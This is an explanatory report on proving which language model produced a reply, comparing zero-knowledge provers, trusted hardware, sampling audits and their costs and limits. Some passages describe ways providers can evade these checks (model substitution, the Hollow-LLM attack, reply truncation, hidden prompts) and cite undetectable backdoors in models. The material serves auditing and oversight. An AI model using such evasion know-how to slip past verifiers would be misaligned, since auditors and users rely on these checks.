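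Each hash should cover the full statement and all earlier messages, for example by feeding the previous challenge into the next hash along with whatever the prover has sent since. The encoding must also be unambiguous. Solberg's transcript puts the length of each message in front of it, so two different sequences of messages cannot have the same encoding. These rules are simple to state, but it is hard to check that a program with thousands of steps follows them everywhere.

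### Proving the proof system correct

Formal verification lets a computer do some of that checking. Researchers write the definitions, theorems and proofs in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. Someone still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it describes the system people use, because the program doesn't check that. Succinct, whose experiment with Claude exposed the mistaken claim of perfect zero knowledge, regards the result as strong evidence that its theorems follow from their assumptions, but not as a substitute for peer review.

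*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* proves soundness for a live verifier that sends uniformly random challenges. It leaves out the Fiat-Shamir transform, citing the result of Khovratovich and colleagues. The theorem also doesn't cover whether the numbers the program derives from its hashes behave like independent random ones.

FlashProve's developers proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge for the protocol in Lean. They also wrote two verifiers. The first is a slow Lean program, which they proved accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The second is a fast C++ program meant for daily use. It has no formal guarantee, but according to Help Net Security, it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof.

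Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code match. A reader who wants to be sure has to go through the Lean statements by hand, with the help of a visualizer the developers supply. Agreement on test proofs gives some assurance about honest proofs, but less about forged ones unless the tests include many of them. A cautious auditor can avoid the question by running the slow verifier.

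No part of the prover has been formally verified. This matters less for soundness, because a faulty prover cannot make a correct verifier accept a false statement. A faulty prover could still leak the weights, for instance by reusing a random mask that should be fresh for each proof. The provider bears that risk, so it has a reason to check the prover's code.

Other projects try to connect the proved theorems more closely to the code that runs. *ArkLib* is a Lean library of formally verified proof systems. Its page points to Aeneas and Hax, tools that translate production Rust code into Lean, where developers can verify it against the library's specifications. These tools do not read C++, so FlashProve's fast verifier would first need a Rust version. *FlashProve-Next* has a Rust verifier and 28 Lean modules, which cover topics including round-by-round soundness. It also labels each technical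 claim by its support, such as a Lean proof, a proof on paper, an assumption or a measurement. These labels show which parts still depend on trusting one independent researcher's preprint.

### A live verifier or a public proof

A verifier that supplies its own randomness avoids much of this trouble. The prover gets one attempt per conversation, the result of Khovratovich and colleagues does not apply, and there is no need to assume that challenges from a hash are as good as random ones. The commitment may still rely on a hash, but it only requires that two inputs with the same output be hard to find.

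With a live verifier, if even a tenth of the 510,000 challenges in a Sable proof needed a 50-millisecond round trip, the waiting alone would add more than 40 minutes to a 92.5-second computation. The interactive proof also convinces only the verifier who took part. A dishonest verifier can choose its challenges to learn about the weights, and many zero-knowledge protocols do not prevent this unless the verifier first commits to its random numbers.

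In an intermediate design, the client sends a fresh nonce that is hashed as part of the statement. The prover then can't start its retries before the request arrives, and requiring a prompt reply limits how long it can search. The nonce gives outsiders no added assurance, since the client could have given it to the prover days earlier.

*FlashProve-Next*, which checks a random sample of the computation, has a public mode and a mode that takes a random seed from outside. The public mode is designed to keep the chance of a successful cheat below 2<sup>−40</sup> even if the prover computes 2<sup>64</sup> hashes. At the default settings, each sample misses a large enough cheat with probability up to ½, so the system takes 105 samples in each of three groups. About 64 of the 105 only offset the prover's retries. The mode with an outside seed allows for 2<sup>30</sup> retries and accepts a 2<sup>−20</sup>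 chance of a successful cheat, so it needs 153 samples in total instead of 315. Proving time is roughly proportional to the number of samples, so proving in this mode takes about half as long.

An evaluator who works directly with a provider can supply its own randomness, and has good reason to when the provider designed the model's circuit. But a customer who wants to forward a proof, or a regulator who wants to file one, has to rely on the hash.

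## What a full proof costs, and what cheaper checks give up

A provider can return a proof with every reply only if four quantities are low enough: proving time relative to running the model, the memory the prover needs, proof size, and verification time. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. In Wang's NanoZK, which proves each layer separately, a verifier can check a 12-layer model in about 22 milliseconds. But proving a single attention step took 0.9 seconds at a width of 16 numbers per token and 184 seconds at a width of 256, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of published figures by the IT company noze.

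Proving times are comparable only if they were measured under similar conditions, including the model, the number of weights each token uses, the number of tokens, the hardware, how many requests the prover handled together, and whether the proof hides the weights. Overhead figures also depend on which inference program is the baseline.

### Earlier provers

In 2024, zkLLM proved inference on 2,048 tokens with Llama-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion weights, in 803 seconds on an NVIDIA A100, a data-center GPU. The proof hid the weights. It was smaller than 200 KB because zkLLM uses a pairing-based commitment. The prover also had to commit to the model once, which took 986 seconds.

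A year later, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) proved a GPT-2 inference, with 124 million weights, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core CPU. Solberg notes that the paper does not state the number of tokens. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. The difference in token count may explain why zkGPT took longer, 160.5 seconds on 16 threads, when Sanjaya and colleagues ran it on 64 tokens.

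To compare systems of different sizes, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of weights and the number of tokens. zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds per weight and token. His own prover, Sable, takes 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B, which is 40 to 64 times less. Part of the gain comes from his GPU, which has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's A100 and a higher clock speed. Sable's proofs, unlike zkLLM's, also don't hide the weights.

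This measure is harder to apply to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion weights, of which a token uses 3.3 billion. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens takes 6.27 picoseconds per token per active weight. Counting all the weights lowers this to 0.68 picoseconds, about the same as for the ordinary 32-billion-weight model. The prover has to commit to and open every weight, and the work for attention doesn't depend on how many experts a token uses.

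### The provers of 2026

DeepProve proves a whole reply. A circuit for token-by-token generation would either grow with the square of the reply's length or have to model the computer's memory, which takes a lot of computation. Gailly and colleagues avoid both by certifying the finished sequence of tokens, as Solberg also does. Gailly and colleagues measured DeepProve as 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems. Spreading the work over several machines raises its speed to 1,855 tokens per minute.

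Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve's proofs as zkSNARKs, non-interactive proofs that are short compared with the model and hide the private values. The figures that Attestable, a start-up, published in August 2026 are the company's own claims.

| System and test | Model | Tokens per second | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
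|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, 1 × 4,096 tokens | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | no |
| Sable, 4 × 4,096 tokens | Qwen2.5-32B | 65 | 239.0 MiB | 26.8 s | no |
| Sable, 1 × 16,384 tokens | Qwen2.5-32B | 41 | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s | no |
| FlashProve, 24 × 1,024 tokens | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 18.8 MB per request | 17–21 s per request | yes |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 2.9 | – | 1–3.7 s | yes |
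| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | – | 1–3.7 s | yes |
| Attestable (claimed), 4 × 4,096 tokens | Gemma 4 31B | 77 | 4.35–7.92 MiB | 0.16–0.65 s | yes |
| Attestable (claimed), 1 × 16,384 tokens | Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 4.35–7.92 MiB | 0.16–0.65 s | yes |

Sable ran on an RTX PRO 6000, while FlashProve and Attestable used an H100. In Solberg's cost model, the two GPUs are roughly equal for this work.

The speeds for Sable, FlashProve and Attestable count every token in the sequence, including the prompt. FlashProve checks one token per request by default, so its speed of 110 tokens per second means about one checked token every nine seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but with a looser test than whether the model ranked that token first.

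FlashProve and Sable both take less time per request when they prove requests in a batch, because the requests share the work on the weights. *Maverick* (2026), a preprint on a different way of checking inference, reports that FlashProve needs 58.8 seconds for a single request, compared with about nine seconds per request in a batch of 24. Sable proves four sequences in 253 seconds, while four separate proofs would take 370 seconds.

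FlashProve is nearly 900 times faster than an earlier system, VerInf, even on a single request. According to Infobae, Anthropic reports that VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same Llama model.

Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents and a 16,384-token proof costs 28 cents, at a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. Those estimates exclude about 24 minutes of compilation the first time the prover runs on a machine.

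### How much slower than inference

Solberg reports that the 4,096-token proof takes 50 times as long as his own serving program, which runs the integer model in 1.86 seconds. The proof takes about 90 times as long as SGLang, a widely used serving program, which runs the model in 8-bit floating point. The second figure is closer to the slowdown a provider would face, since few providers would otherwise serve the integer model.

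Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a common serving program, running the same model in 8-bit floating point on eight H100s. Help Net Security reports a per-GPU overhead of about 72 times across the runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load.

A slow baseline makes a prover's overhead look smaller. Sable's overhead for Qwen3-30B-A3B is 17 times, but the baseline, Solberg's serving program, takes 201 milliseconds to generate each token with that model, compared with 38 milliseconds for the larger Qwen3-32B. Measured against prompt processing alone, the overhead is 41 times.

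The mix of prompt and reply matters even more. A server reads a prompt in parallel but generates a reply one token at a time, which is much slower, while the proof takes about the same time either way. In Solberg's tests, which use a long prompt and only 16 generated tokens, a Qwen3-32B proof takes 53 times as long as inference. If the model instead generated half of the 4,096 tokens, inference would take about 78 seconds at the program's single-user speed of 26.6 tokens per second, and the 122-second proof would take only 1.6 times as long. But providers serve many users at once. With 32 requests together, the program generates 412 tokens per second, and the proof would take more than 20 times as long as inference.

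Published overhead figures can also be wrong. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023) described the overhead of proving a small network as on the order of 1,000 times. But noze points out that the paper's own timings, 0.6 seconds to prove and 0.008 seconds to run, give a factor of 75.

When proving a reply takes 72 times as much GPU time as generating it, a provider that proved every reply would need 72 more GPUs for each one that serves customers. Proving one reply in 100 would take 72% more GPUs than serving alone.

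### Memory, proof size and checking

The values that Sable commits to for 16,384 tokens would fill 2.4 TB at four bytes each. To avoid storing them all, the prover goes through the model twice. It first commits to one layer at a time from input to output, then works backwards, recomputing each layer's values and proving that layer. Memory use peaked at 72 GiB on the GPU and 175 GiB of system memory. Neither a sequence of 32,768 tokens nor a batch of eight 4,096-token sequences fit on a 96 GB GPU.

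FlashProve runs on an 80 GB GPU and also moves the weights through it one layer at a time. It uses about 290 GB of system RAM according to Help Net Security, or about 260 GB according to Solberg. It supports at most 1,024 tokens and works only with mixture-of-experts models, so it currently can't handle most production conversations.

Large proofs mainly burden whoever stores them. A million FlashProve proofs would fill about 19 TB. Solberg reduced his 4,096-token proof from 360 to 134.8 MiB, mostly by packing data into fewer columns, and the prover also got slightly faster. The recursion he plans would shrink the proof further. He estimates that proving the verifier's hashes would add about 5.5 seconds to the 92.5, but he has not yet built the part that proves the verifier's other arithmetic.

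The verifier for each prover takes roughly 20 seconds on one CPU core. Running FlashProve's verifier on 24 threads saves only about four seconds. Solberg expects a fully compiled version of his verifier to take a few seconds.

A verifier with a suitable GPU and a copy of the open weights can run Solberg's integer model in 1.86 seconds, which is faster than checking his proof. The proof is therefore most useful to a verifier who lacks such a GPU or doesn't want to store 33 GB of weights. When the weights are closed, the verifier can't run the model at all.

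### Attestable's claims

If Attestable's figures hold up, its prover is slightly faster than Sable's on the same sequence lengths and a model of similar size. It also hides the weights, and its proofs are at least 30 times smaller. The company says it proves non-linear operations in floating point and uses integers only for matrix products, which would avoid part of the accuracy loss of a pure integer model.

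Outsiders cannot yet check Attestable's claims. According to noze, the company has not named its proof system or published the field, its commitment parameters, a soundness analysis, the proving time or the memory used, and as of 12 August nobody else could rerun the benchmarks. When it announced $20 million in funding, Attestable said practical zero-knowledge proofs were "considered impossible. We solved it." In its technical post, the company calls the same benchmarks alpha results and lists a limit of 16,000 tokens, one sixteenth of what Gemma 4 31B can handle.

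The speeds alone are plausible, since Solberg reached similar ones with published code. The small proofs and fast checks are harder to assess without knowing the method.

### Trusting the hardware

Cheaper checks avoid most of the proving cost, but the verifier has to trust someone or hold something that a full proof makes unnecessary.

With trusted hardware, the verifier has to trust the chip. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a hash of the code they loaded. The client checks the signature to confirm that this code ran on a genuine chip. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that modern CPUs and some AI chips already support this. If the measured code also checks a hash of the weights before loading them, the signature covers the model too. The server can keep its usual floating-point arithmetic, and the weights stay private.

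Companies already use such environments to protect data and weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design in which a security chip measures each stage of the machine's startup, and a separate server releases decryption keys only if the measurements match the expected values. Anthropic calls the design a sketch.

The guarantee depends on the chip maker's secret keys and firmware, and on nobody extracting secrets through side channels such as power use or timing. *FlashProve-Next* adds that the guarantee doesn't extend to AI chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what the H100's confidential mode covers. This gap is serious when the provider is the suspected cheater, because the provider has physical access to the chips.

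*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) combines trusted hardware, a period in which others can challenge a result, and zero-knowledge proofs of randomly chosen steps. In simulations, the system kept 99% of ordinary throughput and added 7 cents per query. Solberg's full proof for 4,096 tokens costs about the same, so the hybrid is not obviously cheaper for long requests, though unlike Sable it hides the weights.

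A provider's own logs require even less computation, but the user has to trust the provider. On Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several companies, logging is off by default, and a log entry records the request and reply but not which weights produced the reply. A signed receipt also requires trusting the provider, because the provider signs it.

### Holding the weights

A verifier with the model can rerun it and compare the results. An exact match requires an integer model or a floating-point setup that never changes. A reader commenting on MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* says it is much harder to keep the setup fixed across a whole company than for one model. One non-deterministic component breaks the match, some of the software is closed, and any update can undo the work of making results reproducible.

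Activation fingerprints tolerate small differences because the verifier reruns the model and tests whether its own activations are close enough to the recorded ones. TOPLOC's record for 4,096 tokens is 33 KB, about 4,000 times smaller than Sable's proof. DiFR instead compares the provider's tokens with those from a reference run that uses the same random seed. The evidence is statistical, so someone has to set a threshold to separate rounding noise from a swapped or compressed model. The verifier also needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed, which a customer of a closed model never has, though an evaluator working inside the provider's offices could.

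A client can check a matrix multiplication using only a small summary of the weights. Suppose the weight matrix has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the client picks the secret numbers 3 and 5. It adds three times the first row to five times the second and stores the result, (50, 58). The server later multiplies the matrix by the input (1, 2) and returns (17, 23). The client computes 3 × 17 + 5 × 23 = 166 and compares it with 50 × 1 + 58 × 2, which is also 166. This is Freivalds' check with most of the computation done in advance. The client's numbers must stay secret, because a server that knew them could return the incorrect result (22, 20), which also gives 166.

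*Maverick* uses stored projections of this kind to check a server's matrix-vector products. For Llama 4, the client keeps 3.3 GB instead of about 400 GB of weights, and the server does no work beyond normal inference. The check depends on a secret, so its result is convincing only to the client who holds that secret and can't serve as evidence for a regulator.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds on private inference, in which servers compute on data they cannot read, so they can't tell when a client is testing them. The resulting scheme was about 15 times faster than a zero-knowledge proof on one pass through Llama-2-7B, but its guarantee is weaker. Private inference is much slower than ordinary inference, partly because the servers exchange a lot of data, so the scheme suits clients who want privacy anyway.

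### Relying on a rival server

A client without the weights can send the same request to two servers and compare the answers. If they differ, a referee has to find out which server is wrong without redoing the whole computation. This is refereed delegation, and Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, include a version with two competing servers. In the usual form, it works like this:

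1. Each server commits to every intermediate state of its computation.
2. The referee asks both for the state at the halfway point. If the two states agree, the first disagreement lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first.
3. The referee keeps halving the range until only one step is left, which it runs itself.

For a computation of a million steps, this takes 20 rounds. The method needs deterministic arithmetic, since honest servers that round differently would disagree. It also needs at least one honest server, and both must have the weights. A model that only one company runs has no independent second server.

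Proof-of-sampling schemes have other operators check a random share of a provider's replies and fine the provider for wrong ones. If cheating saves the provider one cent per reply and checkers test one reply in 100, the fine must be more than about a dollar to make cheating unprofitable. The scheme works only if the provider has put up money it can lose and the checkers don't collude with it. The checkers also need the model, so the scheme is again limited to models that several operators can run.

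### Checking a random sample

A provider can also commit to the whole computation and prove only a few steps that it could not predict. If a fraction *s* of the steps is wrong and the verifier checks *k* steps at random, the probability of finding at least one wrong step is

1 − (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>.

Checking 10 randomly sampled steps finds an error with probability 99.9% if half the steps are wrong, but only 9.6% if one step in 100 is wrong. With one wrong step in 100, it takes 459 samples to reach 99%.

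Anchuri and colleagues have the prover record the computation in a Merkle tree and open the entries along randomly chosen paths. They tested this on ResNet-18, an image network, and on Llama-2-7B, where it cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds. Substituting a different model changes almost every intermediate value, so checking a few paths is likely to detect it. A provider that alters only a few values near the output would probably go undetected.

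The same formula applies to whole replies. If a provider hosting an open model secretly sends 1% of its requests to a cheaper model, an auditor who demands full proofs of 459 random replies has a 99% chance of catching it. If each reply is 4,096 tokens, producing the proofs with Sable would take about 12 hours on one GPU and cost about $29. The audit requires the provider to commit to its replies before the auditor chooses which ones to check, and to serve the integer model.

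*FlashProve-Next* samples steps within a single reply. Its security claim covers only providers whose computation is wrong by at least a set fraction, 50% by default. A lower threshold takes more samples in each of the three groups, which raises the proving cost:

| Threshold | Samples per group | Total samples | Cost relative to default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
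| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The paper says that at the default threshold, a provider could skip just under half the computation in a group, or replace just under half the tokens, in every reply and still pass. By the detection formula, this is an overstatement. If every sampled step has to pass, a provider with 49% wrong steps would pass 105 samples with a probability of about 2<sup>−102</sup>. The check is weaker against smaller deviations. With 1% wrong steps, the provider passes in 35% of attempts. With 10%, it passes about once in 64,000 attempts, which is feasible if a hash picks the samples and the provider can retry in private. Under those conditions, a provider that can compute 2<sup>40</sup> hashes could pass with about 23% wrong steps.

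The paper argues that common ways of saving money produce errors far above the threshold, since sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every step wrong. It also lists shortcuts that its checks would miss. One is to drop most earlier tokens, because attention gives them so little weight that dropping them changes the result by less than rounding does. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a provider that knew exactly which tokens to drop could skip 34 to 55% of the computation at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens if the proof checked only the outputs of attention. Checking one more value per row reduced this to 19 to 37%.

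Sampling should save the most work for large models and long replies, because the number of samples stays the same. Published timings do not show this yet. With 153 samples, proving Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds of GPU time, nearly five times as long as Sable's full proof for a model more than 50 times larger. Some of that time went to hiding the weights, and the sampled proof is only 8 MiB.

### Choosing a method

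The choice depends mainly on whether the verifier can have the weights and whether anyone else has to be convinced later.

| Situation | Suitable method | What remains to trust or accept |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, verifier has a GPU | Run the model again, with an exact comparison for an integer model or activation fingerprints for a floating-point one | A statistical threshold, if the arithmetic is not exact |
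| Open weights, verifier has only a CPU | A full proof without zero knowledge, such as Sable's | A download of over 100 MB and an integer model |
| Closed weights, a few important replies | A full zero-knowledge proof, such as FlashProve's | At most 1,024 tokens, and an integer model |
| Closed weights, every reply | Trusted hardware | The chip maker, and the provider's physical access to the chips |
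| Live audit | Full proofs of replies that the auditor picks at random after the provider has committed to them | Rare deviations can escape |
| Public record | A full non-interactive proof, with zero knowledge if the weights are closed | The hash function, and about 19 MB of storage per request at FlashProve's size |

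## What an accepted proof does not show

Suppose a law firm uses a hosted model with secret weights to review contracts. It sends a 700-token input x, containing a price clause and a question about whether the supplier may raise its prices. The provider returns a 200-token reply y with a proof, which the firm's verifier accepts. If the proof system is sound and the verifier has no bugs, the firm knows that the provider has weights matching the commitment C, and that the public architecture with those weights turns x into y.

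The firm probably wants to conclude more than this, for instance that the model it pays for wrote the whole reply and that the reply is right. Whether it can draw these conclusions depends on where C came from and on what the statement includes in x and y. Some also depend on facts that no proof of inference covers.

### Which model answered

The commitment C does not identify the model it was made from, so the firm has to get C from someone it trusts. Otherwise the provider could commit to a cheaper model than the one it promised and still produce a valid proof for every reply.

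With open weights, the firm can recompute the commitment itself. If the commitment is hiding, as FlashProve's is, it also depends on random numbers, so the provider has to publish those too. This is safe only because the weights are already public.

With closed weights, outsiders cannot check that the weights belong to the named model, but they can use C to check whether the weights have changed. If the firm tried the model on old contracts in March, and the proofs from March and June have the same C, the same weights produced both sets of replies. The scales and lookup tables must match too.

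"The advertised model" usually means the version that the developer released, which normally uses 16-bit floating point. Sable's statement concerns only the integer model and, as Solberg notes, does not involve the 16-bit original. In FlashProve's main test, the commitment covers a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick that, according to Infobae, a third party had published. A proof under that commitment identifies the third party's version but gives no evidence that this version came from Meta's weights or performs as well. For an open model, anyone can check whether the version came from the original weights by rerunning the conversion. For a closed model, the provider could publish test scores for the integer version, with proofs that the committed weights achieved them.

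### How large the model is

An accepted proof does not show that each reply took the computing work of a model the size of the one in the statement. The architecture in the statement is public, so the firm knows how many weights C covers. The provider has shown that it holds suitable weights and that all the equations between the layers are true, but the statement puts no lower limit on the work it took to find values that satisfy those equations.

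Caching is a harmless example. At temperature 0, Sable's reply to a given prompt is always the same, so a server can store the reply with its proof and send both again when someone repeats the prompt. The second reply takes almost no computation, and its proof is just as valid.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that a provider with private weights can produce valid proofs for a large declared model while doing far less computation than its size suggests. Each proof establishes a true statement, so this is not a flaw in the cryptography. The finding doesn't apply when the weights are public or when someone has tied the commitment to a known reference model.

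Gong and colleagues cite an example of this mistake in the glossary of Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, which describes a proof of inference as a certificate with details such as the model's size. They suggest that behavioral tests, comparisons with a reference model or measurements from the provider's machines could expose an exaggerated model size, but they did not test any of these methods.

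A model's size matters little to the law firm, which can measure quality on its own contracts, but it matters more to a regulator whose rules depend on parameter counts or computing power. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists, as one use, letting regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference, in support of rules that would pace AI development. A regulator could work out from the number of proved tokens how busy the hardware was only if it also knew the least computation those tokens could have required. It could estimate that minimum for weights it has examined, but not for weights it has never seen.

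### How much of the reply the proof covers

Because a FlashProve proof covers one token by default, the law firm's proof might show only that the model ranks the 200th token of the reply highest, given the 700 tokens of the prompt and the first 199 tokens of the reply. Those 199 tokens are part of the input, so the proof would be equally valid if a person had typed them. To cover the whole reply this way, the provider would have to prove 200 windows of text, which would take roughly half an hour on one GPU at about nine seconds each.

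FlashProve's optional setting checks every token of a stored reply in one proof. According to Ticong, the researchers found no measurable difference in speed, which makes sense because one pass over the finished text gives the model's scores at every position. But its looser test accepts any tokens whose scores stay within configured limits, so an accepted proof doesn't show how the text was generated. If the limits are generous, a reply from a different model can pass as long as the committed model gives each of its tokens a high enough score. The firm would need to know the limits and how often text from other models stays within them.

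Most chat services choose tokens partly at random, so a model can give many different replies to one prompt. Sable makes the choice checkable by fixing the randomness. Suppose the three best candidates for the next token have scores of 0, 1 and 2 below the maximum, after division by the temperature:

1. The model converts the scores into the whole numbers 4,096, 1,507 and 554, which are proportional to e<sup>−x</sup>. They add up to 6,157.
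2. A hash of the seed and the token's position gives a fraction between 0 and 1, say 0.7.
3. The model multiplies the total by this fraction and rounds down, which gives 4,309. This is at least 4,096 but less than 4,096 + 1,507 = 5,603, so the second candidate is the only correct choice.

The client's nonce keeps the server from choosing the seed, but the server could still refuse to answer until the client sends a nonce that produces a reply the operator wants. If one seed in four produced such a reply, the server would refuse three times on average before answering. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt, or reveal a nonce only after the server has committed to answering.

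A proof can also cover every token the firm received and still mislead the firm if the provider cut the reply short. Suppose the model's full reply begins "Yes, the supplier may raise its prices, but only after 90 days' notice." If the provider stops after the word "prices", FlashProve accepts the fragment as a complete reply. Sable's verifier rejects the fragment unless it reaches the maximum length. That maximum is part of the statement, so the firm can see whether the provider set it very low.

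The systems compare as follows:

| | FlashProve, default | FlashProve, every token | Sable | *FlashProve-Next* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens checked | one | all in the stored reply | all generated tokens | a random sample |
| Test for each token | the model's top choice | a score within set limits | an exact match, including seeded sampling | the committed sampling rule, with a set share of violations tolerated |
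| Reply cut short | passes as a shorter reply | passes as a shorter reply | fails | the stopping rule is part of the statement |
| Model | integer | integer | integer | floating-point, within a rounding tolerance |

The proof always covers tokens, but the firm reads text, so Sable's client has to convert the text into tokens itself and check that they match those in the statement. If it relies on the provider's conversion, the proof could cover a different text from the one on the firm's screen.

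### When and how the provider computed the reply

A valid proof is not a record of the original computation. Razzaq notes that FlashProve proves requests later, in batches. A provider can also send replies without proofs, wait until an auditor picks a reply to check, and then recompute the intermediate values needed for the proof.

*FlashProve-Next* claims to show that the provider holds a set of intermediate values consistent with the committed model, but explicitly does not claim to show which GPU computed them or when. The paper argues that recomputing the values later costs at least as much as honest inference, so a provider can't save money this way.

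The law firm may have concerns besides cost. Its contract is confidential, and the proof gives no evidence about which country the servers were in, who read the prompt or whether the provider kept a copy. Trusted hardware can provide some evidence about the machine and the code it ran. A fresh nonce shows that the provider made the proof after the request arrived, but it gives little evidence of when the provider computed the reply.

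The provider may also have served one version of the model and proved another. If a 16-bit model wrote the reply and the committed integer model gives the same tokens, a proof for the integer model is valid, and the firm isn't harmed because it received the text the committed model would have written. In a long reply, the two versions usually diverge somewhere, and the provider then can't produce an exact proof for the text it sent. It could run the integer model and prove the new reply instead, so the firm must check the proof against the text it relied on.

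A missing or failed proof doesn't show that the provider cheated. Ticong makes this point about the floating-point replies in Anthropic's test, none of which matched the integer model throughout. Checking the floating-point run requires a method that tolerates rounding, such as activation fingerprints or *FlashProve-Next*.

### Hidden prompts and tools

A system prompt can change the answer completely, and the law firm's proof covers the prompt only if the statement includes it. Sable's statement includes everything the model read, which rules out secret system prompts.

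*FlashProve-Next* uses a commitment to the prompt instead, so the prompt can stay secret, and its proofs also cover the model's private reasoning. The firm can tell that the prompt hasn't changed between proofs that use the same commitment, but it can't see the prompt's contents. The proofs are valid even if the prompt instructs the model to favor suppliers. To detect this, an auditor would have to read the prompt and confirm that it matches the commitment.

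Tools raise a similar problem. Suppose the model looks up the law on price increases before it answers. The search result becomes part of the model's input, and the proof shows at most that the model computed its output correctly from that input. If the search tool returned an outdated law, or the provider altered the result, the reply could be wrong even though the proof is valid. *FlashProve-Next* lists the truth of tool outputs as outside its goals. The firm could run the search itself, or use a legal database that signs its results and check the signature on the text that went into the model.

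A service may also use several models for one reply. One might write the answer, another summarize the reasoning for display, a third block unsafe content, and a fourth condense the earlier messages in a long conversation. *FlashProve-Next* excludes the additional models from its first version and suggests a separate commitment for each model. Until the proofs cover those models, a proof for the main model would not show whether a filter had changed or whether the displayed summary matched the reasoning.

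### The replies without a proof

A proof for one reply is no evidence about the others. If customers have to ask for a proof in advance, a provider can use the advertised model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. Customers can catch this with spot checks only if the provider commits to its replies before it learns which ones it will have to prove.

Checking a random sample of proofs supports only a limited conclusion. If an auditor picks 100 of 10,000 replies at random and all 100 proofs pass, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the replies were altered, so almost 300 could still have been. If the provider altered only 10 replies, perhaps those to one customer, the sample would miss all of them about 90% of the time. A customer worried about being singled out has to ask for proofs of its own replies.

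The auditor also has to decide how to treat missing proofs. If the provider fails to prove 4 of the 100 replies and blames an outage, dropping them from the sample would let it hide dishonest replies by failing to prove them. Counting them as failures is safer, but unfair to a provider whose system often fails for innocent reasons. *FlashProve-Next* sets a target that an honest service should fail to prove at most about one reply in a million. If a system met this target, an auditor could treat almost every missing proof as suspicious.

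The list of replies must also be complete, since an auditor cannot pick a reply that the provider left out. Each customer can ask the provider to show that the replies it received are in the committed list.

### Truth, safety and bias

A valid proof can accompany a wrong answer. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B gets 18.2% of the MMLU exam questions wrong, and a provider could attach a valid proof to each wrong answer. If the law firm's model gives a wrong reading of the price clause, the proof shows that the committed weights produced that reading.

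An accepted proof does not show that a model is free of harmful behavior. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and a proof for a triggered reply is as valid as any other. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier that no efficient test can detect by querying the model. So an evaluator may miss a backdoor even when testing the exact model the prover committed to.

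An accepted proof also does not show that a model is unbiased. In the bank example from Balbás and colleagues, the proof shows that the bank used no undeclared data. But if the declared data include a postcode, the model may still treat ethnic groups differently, because where people live often correlates with ethnicity. To detect this, someone has to compare the model's decisions across groups.

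Supporters of provable inference can accept all of this. Anthropic presents the proofs as an answer to a narrower problem, that users cannot check which model responded. Ticong likewise says that accuracy, safety and suitability for a task still need separate evaluation. The case for proofs is that they tie such an evaluation to a specific model. An evaluator can spend months testing a model, but the public learns little from the findings if the provider can quietly serve a different one. With a commitment to the tested weights, the findings apply to every reply with a valid proof under that commitment. If someone discovers a backdoor a year later, stored proofs also show which replies came from the affected weights.

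This is a good argument, but the evaluation has to match what the proofs cover. An evaluator that tested the 16-bit model has only indirect evidence about the integer one. The system prompt has to match too, since a model that refuses dangerous requests under one prompt may comply under another. Conversation length is currently the hardest condition to match. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, so if a model misbehaves only late in long conversations, no FlashProve proof can cover those replies.

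## Using proofs in audits, evaluations and regulation

Suppose a health regulator lets hospitals use only those language models that an independent evaluator has tested on questions about drug doses. The developer of one such model keeps its weights secret. With proofs, the regulator can tie the evaluator's results to the replies that hospitals later receive, as follows:

1. The developer builds the integer model it will serve and commits to the weights. It publishes the commitment in a public log, with a hash of the lookup tables, the system prompt and the generation settings.
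2. The evaluator chooses its questions, sends them to the developer and gets back replies, each with a proof.
3. The evaluator scores the replies and signs a report that contains both the scores and the commitment. The regulator adds the commitment to its list of approved models.
4. The provider serves the model to hospitals and commits to its replies. It attaches a proof to each reply, or proves the ones that the regulator later picks at random.
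5. When the developer changes the model, it publishes a new commitment and the evaluator repeats the tests.

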